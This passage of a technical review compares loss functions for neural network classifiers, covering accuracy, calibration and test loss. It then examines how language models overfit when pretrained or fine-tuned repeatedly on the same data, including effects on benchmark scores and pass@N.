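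| Task | Network | Error: cross-entropy | Error: squared loss | Error: squared loss, equal epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | Recurrent and convolutional | 30.6% | 26.8% | 27.5% |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | BERT, a pretrained transformer | 17.9% | 16.2% | 16.4% |
| Transcribing audiobooks (Librispeech), word errors | Convolutional and recurrent | 10.6% | 9.8% | 10.3% |
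| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 3.7% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet | 23.0% | 25.4% | 25.4% |

The count of 22 makes the squared loss look stronger than it was. In the 14 language tasks it won nine times, tied three and lost two, and six of the nine wins were by 0.4 percentage points or less. But the test was in some ways unfair to the squared loss, because Hui and Belkin kept published settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, though they changed the learning rate and, for tasks with many classes, the scale of the loss. The results also depended on when training stopped. On the audiobooks, training with both losses for the same number of epochs cut the squared loss's advantage from 0.8 points to 0.3.

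They also had to remove the softmax, which seemed to hinder training with the squared loss. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) offers an explanation based on a simplified model. When the squared loss is applied to softmax probabilities, the speed of learning is that of cross-entropy multiplied by K/(K − 1) × p(1 − p), where K is the number of classes and p is the probability given to the correct class. At the start p is 1/K, so the factor is also 1/K. With 1,000 classes, learning therefore begins 1,000 times more slowly at the same learning rate.

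Even without the softmax, the squared loss has trouble with many classes, because one output should be 1 while hundreds should be 0. For most tasks with 42 or more classes, Hui and Belkin raised the target for the correct output to 15 or 30, and with 1,000 classes they also weighted the error on that output 15 times as heavily. They did not rescale the loss for one language task with 204 classes, which was one of the two tasks where the squared loss did worse. A comparison with many classes therefore tests the choice of output scale as well as the loss.

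In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the squared loss, using one target per class, spaced equally around a sphere. They chose between two combinations of learning rate and batch size for each loss. On CIFAR-100, replacing cross-entropy with the squared loss lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 79.8% to 78.9% but raised a Wide ResNet's from 77.9% to 79.7%. Which loss gives higher accuracy seems to depend as much on the network as on the data.

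More recent theory supports using the squared loss for classification. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves fast convergence rates for this loss when the true class probabilities stay away from one half, and cites Hui and Belkin's results as a reason for studying it. In linear models with enough features, the squared loss gives the same classifier as the hinge and logistic losses.

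### Finite targets and calibration

With two classes labelled ±1, the best output under the squared loss is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the positive class. For p = 0.9 it is 0.8, and it never exceeds 1, even when the positive label is certain. We can therefore read probabilities directly from the outputs, as Hu and colleagues did using the corresponding formula for several classes. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 1.0% for the squared loss and 2.8% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.8% and 9.4%.

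*Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (Hui, Belkin and Wright, 2023) seems to contradict this, but much of the calibration error it reports comes from the rule that turns outputs into probabilities. On MNIST, the calibration error was 75% for the squared loss and 1.6% for cross-entropy, although both networks were 97.7% accurate. Hui, Belkin and Wright passed the outputs through a softmax, which turns an output of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine into a probability of only 23% for the correct digit. A network that hits its targets therefore looks extremely underconfident, and the difference between 97.7% and 23% accounts for nearly all of the 75%. With 100 classes, the same outputs give a probability under 3%, but raising the target from 1 to 10 gives 99.6%.

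Hui and colleagues also proposed their own loss, squentropy, which adds the average squared output of the wrong classes to the cross-entropy. This keeps the wrong outputs near 0 but doesn't limit the correct one. Squentropy had the best or equal best accuracy on 24 of 34 tasks and the lowest calibration error on 26 of 32, mostly with settings tuned for cross-entropy. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 76.7% to 77.5% and cut the calibration error from 17.9% to 10.9%. In the three networks that Hui and colleagues checked, the last layer's weights also stayed much smaller than under cross-entropy.

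Calibration improves more than accuracy, and more consistently, as one would expect if a finite target mainly limits the scale of the outputs. But temperature scaling can remove much of the same calibration error after training, so calibration alone is a weak reason to change the loss.

### Do the differences disappear in large networks?

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, argue that different losses perform largely the same if the network is large enough and trains for long enough. They compared cross-entropy, the squared loss and two variants of cross-entropy. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently, and label smoothing moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes.

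Their explanation is neural collapse, a pattern in the activations that feed the last layer. Late in training, the activations for all training images of a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes become equally far apart. Zhou and colleagues proved that this arrangement is the only optimum for a broad family of losses with weight decay, in a model that treats the activations as free variables. Earlier work had studied the squared loss separately.

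On CIFAR-10, they varied the width of a Wide ResNet eightfold and trained for 100 to 800 epochs. The largest accuracy gap between losses was 1.04 points for the narrowest network and shortest run, and 0.36 points for the widest and longest. On miniImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the ranking changed too:

| Loss | Narrow network, 100 epochs | Wide network, 800 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.95% | 79.30% |
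| Squared | 69.15% | 79.62% |
| Focal | 70.20% | 79.32% |
| Label smoothing | 70.40% | 80.20% |

Cross-entropy went from first to last, although the final differences are small. A loss that does best in a short run of a small network may simply train it faster. On miniImageNet, Zhou and colleagues changed width and training time together, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

All these networks used weight decay, which keeps the outputs finite, so the result does not carry over to long training without it. Neural collapse concerns the training images, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that similar activations on those images need not produce similar predictions on new ones. They tested no hinge loss, and their theorem does not cover the Weston–Watkins version. The theorem requires that the loss reach a certain lower bound only when the outputs for the wrong classes are equal, but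 the straight-line parts of the hinge also reach that bound when those outputs are unequal.

### The exponential loss on CIFAR

Comparisons of losses on deep networks usually leave out the exponential loss. It is not among the twelve losses Janocha and Czarnecki compared, or the four in Zhou and colleagues' study. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, did test a multiclass version, the sum of e^(z_j − z_y) over the wrong classes. They trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs with weight decay and picked the best of three learning rates for each loss.

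| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 87.4% | 57.9% |
| Halfway between exponential and cross-entropy | 90.3% | 65.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 92.6% | 70.9% |

The exponential loss did clearly worse, and the intermediate loss came out in between on both data sets. The standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.6 points.

Mao and colleagues explain the order by their consistency bounds, in which the exponential loss has the larger minimisability gap. But these are upper bounds on the error, so they can't establish which loss will lead to more mistakes. The gradients suggest a simpler explanation. If S is the exponential loss on an example, its cross-entropy is log(1 + S), and the network assigns the correct class a probability of p = 1/(1 + S). The gradient of the exponential loss is therefore 1/p times that of cross-entropy. An example whose correct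 class has a probability of one in a thousand gets a thousand times the weight it would get under cross-entropy.

This also makes the comparison less fair. At the start of training on CIFAR-100, p is about 0.01 for every image, so the gradient of the exponential loss is about 100 times larger than that of cross-entropy. The lowest learning rate tried, 0.01, therefore moves the weights about as far under the exponential loss as the highest, 1, does under cross-entropy. Lower rates might have narrowed the gap, particularly on CIFAR-100, where it was 13 points.

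The multiclass exponential loss meets the condition in Zhou and colleagues' theorem because e^x is strictly convex, so in their idealised model it has the same optimal arrangement as cross-entropy. The five-point accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 suggests either that training did not get close to that optimum or that two losses can share an optimum and still differ in accuracy.

Mao and colleagues report accuracy but not test loss, so we rely on theory and on results from boosting to predict the exponential test loss in deep networks.

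### Accuracy beside test loss

The comparisons provide little information about test loss, so the last column of this table relies mostly on the training theory and experiments described earlier. For the squared loss, it follows the summary of double-descent experiments by Liu and colleagues.

| Loss | Test accuracy relative to cross-entropy | Test loss once the network fits its training data |
|---|---|---|
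| Cross-entropy | – | Tends to rise if some test examples remain misclassified, unless weight decay or early stopping limits the outputs |
| Plain hinge | Better on MNIST, mixed on SVHN and CIFAR-10 (*EXACT*) | Stops changing when the training loss reaches zero |
| Squared hinge | 0.1 to 2.1 points higher (Tang) | Stops changing in the same way, but can be very high near the fitting threshold |
| Exponential | 5 points lower on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 (Mao and colleagues) | Should rise much faster than cross-entropy, according to theory |
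| Squared, without softmax | From 2.4 points lower to 3.8 higher (Hui and Belkin) | Peaks near the fitting threshold, then falls as networks grow |
| Squentropy | From 1.3 points lower to 2.0 higher on language and vision (Hui and colleagues) | Should still rise without weight decay, because the correct class's output has no finite target |

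## Language models trained repeatedly on the same data

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training its language model GPT-3 further on a small set of examples, a process called fine-tuning, so that it would follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the fine-tuned models' validation loss began to worsen after one epoch. Further epochs still improved people's ratings of the answers and the scores from a reward model, a network that predicts such ratings. The human ratings are the stronger evidence, because the reward model could itself overfit in a single pass through its data.

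A language model is a classifier with many classes. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs one number per vocabulary entry, and the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. The input is all the preceding text, and the label is the token that follows. Training minimises the average cross-entropy per token, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of 10.8 nats.

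### How much text a model can memorise

In a single pass through a corpus, every batch is new to the model, so the training loss on that batch also estimates the test loss. From the second pass on, the model can lower its training loss by memorising. Long stretches of preceding text rarely recur in a corpus, so nearly every input has only one label, the next token, and a large enough model can fit all the labels.

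*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured this capacity with random bit strings, which a model can only memorise. GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Double descent began where the data exceeded this capacity, so the capacity is a fitting threshold measured in bits.

By this measure, fine-tuned models are heavily overparameterised. A model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, can store nearly 6,000 bits per token, and 16 bits are enough to specify any token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Models are less clearly overparameterised in pretraining, the initial training on general text. If the loss on fresh text is 3 nats per token, memorising a token takes about 4.3 bits. A model with one billion parameters and 1.5 billion training tokens can store only 2.4 bits per token, so it could memorise roughly half of its data.

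### Pretraining on repeated text

A few repetitions do little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), no model overfitted when the data was repeated four times, but models trained mostly on next-token prediction overfitted at 128 repetitions. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) used 10 to 100 million tokens of web text and found that validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs. Larger models reached their minimum sooner.

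Validation loss can rise steeply after reaching its minimum. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained a model with 134 million parameters on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. The validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.97 nats after about five epochs, then rose to 7.80 nats by epoch 32. The geometric mean probability that the model assigned to the correct token therefore fell from 1 in 144 to 1 in 2,440.

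In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with one billion parameters on 1.5 billion tokens for 64 epochs. Its scores on multiple-choice benchmarks kept improving after its validation loss began to rise.

Such benchmarks compare the model's losses on the possible answers. Suppose the right answer has a total loss of 40 nats and the best wrong one 41, and further training raises these to 50 and 53. The model still chooses the right answer despite its higher loss, and the gap has grown from 1 nat to 3. Ni and colleagues found that, on average, the losses on right and wrong answers both rose and the gap between them widened. The benchmark scores are better evidence of improvement than the gap, which would be weak evidence alone because it is a raw margin and can grow simply from larger outputs.

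Task scores can also fall, usually after the validation loss has begun to rise. Ni and colleagues saw this with 0.5 billion tokens repeated 192 times. With one billion tokens and 96 epochs, enlarging the model from one to eight billion parameters also lowered its scores. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on three billion tokens for 120 epochs. Its validation loss began to rise around epoch 28, and its scores on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, began to fall around epoch 84. This model could store less than one bit per token, so a model can overfit even when it is far too small to memorise all its training data.

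Regularisation helped, but it did not always improve loss and accuracy together. Gao and colleagues found that the usual weight decay of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting. Raising it to 0.5 increased average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 50.0%, and 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers increased it to 51.3%. The same dropout in the attention layers stopped the validation loss from rising but barely improved task scores. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay was 30 times the standard amount, and in that study the improvements in validation loss came with better benchmark scores.

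Averaging the outputs of several models also reduces the late rise in loss. Yang and colleagues found that four averaged models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model twice as wide, for the same computation. In their theory, they attribute the late rise to random variation between models, much as Geiger and colleagues explained the benefit of averaging hinge-loss networks. But the theory uses the squared loss, so it doesn't account for the growth in outputs that cross-entropy encourages.

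Diffusion language models overfit later than next-token models. They learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so each pass hides different tokens in the same text. Ni and colleagues trained one with a billion parameters on a billion tokens for 480 epochs. It scored 56% on HellaSwag, compared with 41% for next-token models, and 33% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with 29%. Gao and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of diffusion training by hiding random input tokens from a next-token model, which suggests that the masking matters more than the diffusion loss.

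### Fine-tuning on repeated examples

Repetition can help much more when the examples demonstrate long reasoning. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained every model for 51,200 steps of one example each, without weight decay, and varied the number of distinct examples. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

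| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B: training tokens predicted correctly | Olmo3-7B: task accuracy | Qwen3-8B: task accuracy | Qwen3-4B: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B's validation loss rose substantially with the number of epochs, while its task accuracy more than doubled and then levelled off. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, lost most of its accuracy gain. Since more epochs also meant fewer distinct examples, the table does not show how much of the harm came from repetition and how much from having less data.

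Much of the improvement came from learning to finish. After one epoch, only 31% of Olmo3-7B's attempts at GPQA questions ended before the length limit, and 13% of all attempts were correct. After 16 epochs, 99% ended and 40% were correct. Among the attempts that ended, accuracy hardly changed, at 43% and 41%. (The attempts that ended after one epoch may have been on easier questions, which would hide some improvement in reasoning.)

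O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models with eight billion parameters on 5,000 examples of each of four business tasks. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs, and by eight epochs it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. Scores on the trained task held steady or improved, but the models often became worse at following other instructions. In one case, accuracy on a general instruction-following test fell from 73% after two epochs to 34% after eight. The task scores are a lenient measure, because O'Neill and colleagues had refined the training examples until they passed the same evaluation.

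In other cases, repetition harms performance on the trained task itself. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, reports fine-tuning a large model for five epochs. Validation loss rose from the first epoch on, while scores for word overlap with reference answers peaked at the second or third epoch and then dropped sharply.

### Fewer problems solved in many attempts

Overconfidence can do more harm when a model makes many attempts at each problem. Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N independent attempts. It is useful when a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 mathematics problems to give answers without reasoning first, and tested it on 500 others.

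| Epoch | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

A higher chance of success per attempt always raises pass@N on a single problem, but a higher average chance across several problems may not. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another has a 10% chance on each. The first model's pass@N is 50% for every N. The second model's is 10% for one attempt and 52% for seven, and it approaches 100% as N grows. Chen and colleagues confirmed that their model grew more confident in its most likely answers during training, although few of its highly confident answers were correct.

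One proposed replacement for cross-entropy is −log(1 − (1 − p)^N), where p is the probability of the correct answer. For N = 256, its gradient is 58% of cross-entropy's at p = 1/256, but only 3% at p = 0.02. When p is close to 1, the loss is approximately (1 − p)^N, so it still has an exponential tail. But in practice it resembles the hinge loss, because examples that the model already has a fair chance of solving almost stop affecting training.

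Cross-entropy did much less harm when the model learned to write out its reasoning. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell slightly to 60.9% after five. After five epochs, a version of the new loss had a higher pass@64 than cross-entropy, at 64.3%, but a lower pass@1, at 7.8% compared with 9.9%.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found the same conflict between pass@1 and pass@N in two smaller models trained for ten epochs. They suggest that the cause resembles the unbounded growth of weights that Soudry and colleagues proved for linear classifiers. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version of the model restored most of the lost pass@N and also improved pass@1. Raising the sampling temperature could not achieve both, so the problem is not just the scale of the outputs. In a model with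 seven billion parameters trained on more varied reasoning data, pass@N still improved, but more slowly. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of pass@5 or pass@10 in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This does not contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, which come from supervised fine-tuning and show the clearest decline at much larger N.

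Fine-tuning can also worsen probability calibration. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration of the next token from calibration of whole answers, and note that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated in both senses. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* that calibration became significantly worse after instruction tuning. Label smoothing helped, though much less in some settings.

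### Where the comparison with image classifiers is weak

A clear photograph of a cat has one right label, but a sentence can usually continue in several ways. If two next tokens are equally likely, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token and predicts the wrong one half the time. Cross-entropy on new text therefore cannot reach zero. Wrong predictions are also common in text. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B's most likely token was wrong for 24% of the training tokens, whereas the CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues ended with a validation error of 9%. Since wrongly predicted examples account for the late rise in test loss, we should expect overconfidence to raise test loss sooner for text than for images.

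A wrong answer at the end of a long text does not have the same effect as a flipped label on an image, although memorising one of several valid continuations resembles fitting a noisy label. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on reasoning that ended in wrong answers. The model scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% after training on reasoning that ended in correct answers. The wrong answers may have come from harder and more instructive problems, and most of the tokens before them may still have been useful.

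Larger outputs can also change what a language model writes, although they don't change an image classifier's predictions. A language model usually samples its next token at random, and if two tokens have outputs that differ by 1, doubling the outputs raises the more likely one's share from 73% to 88%. Some of the gain in single-attempt accuracy may therefore come from less random sampling. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to almost zero training loss on very small data sets, and people preferred the resulting text even when the model always chose its most likely token. Larger outputs cannot explain this result, because rescaling does not affect that choice, so training must have changed which tokens ranked highest.

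The biggest difference between studies of language models and image classifiers is in what researchers measure. For a language model, the equivalent of test error is the share of held-out tokens it predicts wrongly. Kopiczko and colleagues measured token accuracy on training text, but on validation text they measured loss and entropy. Benchmark scores depend on whole answers, often to questions unlike the validation text. So if validation loss and benchmark scores both rise, that does not establish that token error held steady or fell.

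Validation loss can still be a good guide when comparing different models. *InfoLaw* (2026), which studied training with repeated data, found a nearly linear relation between loss on benchmark text and task performance. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes held-out cross-entropy as a common measure of progress across AI developers. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the figures OpenAI published with this proposal compare 13 base models on one fixed set of the company's code. These comparisons involve separately trained models, whereas the conflicts between loss and task scores mostly appear as training continues on the same examples.
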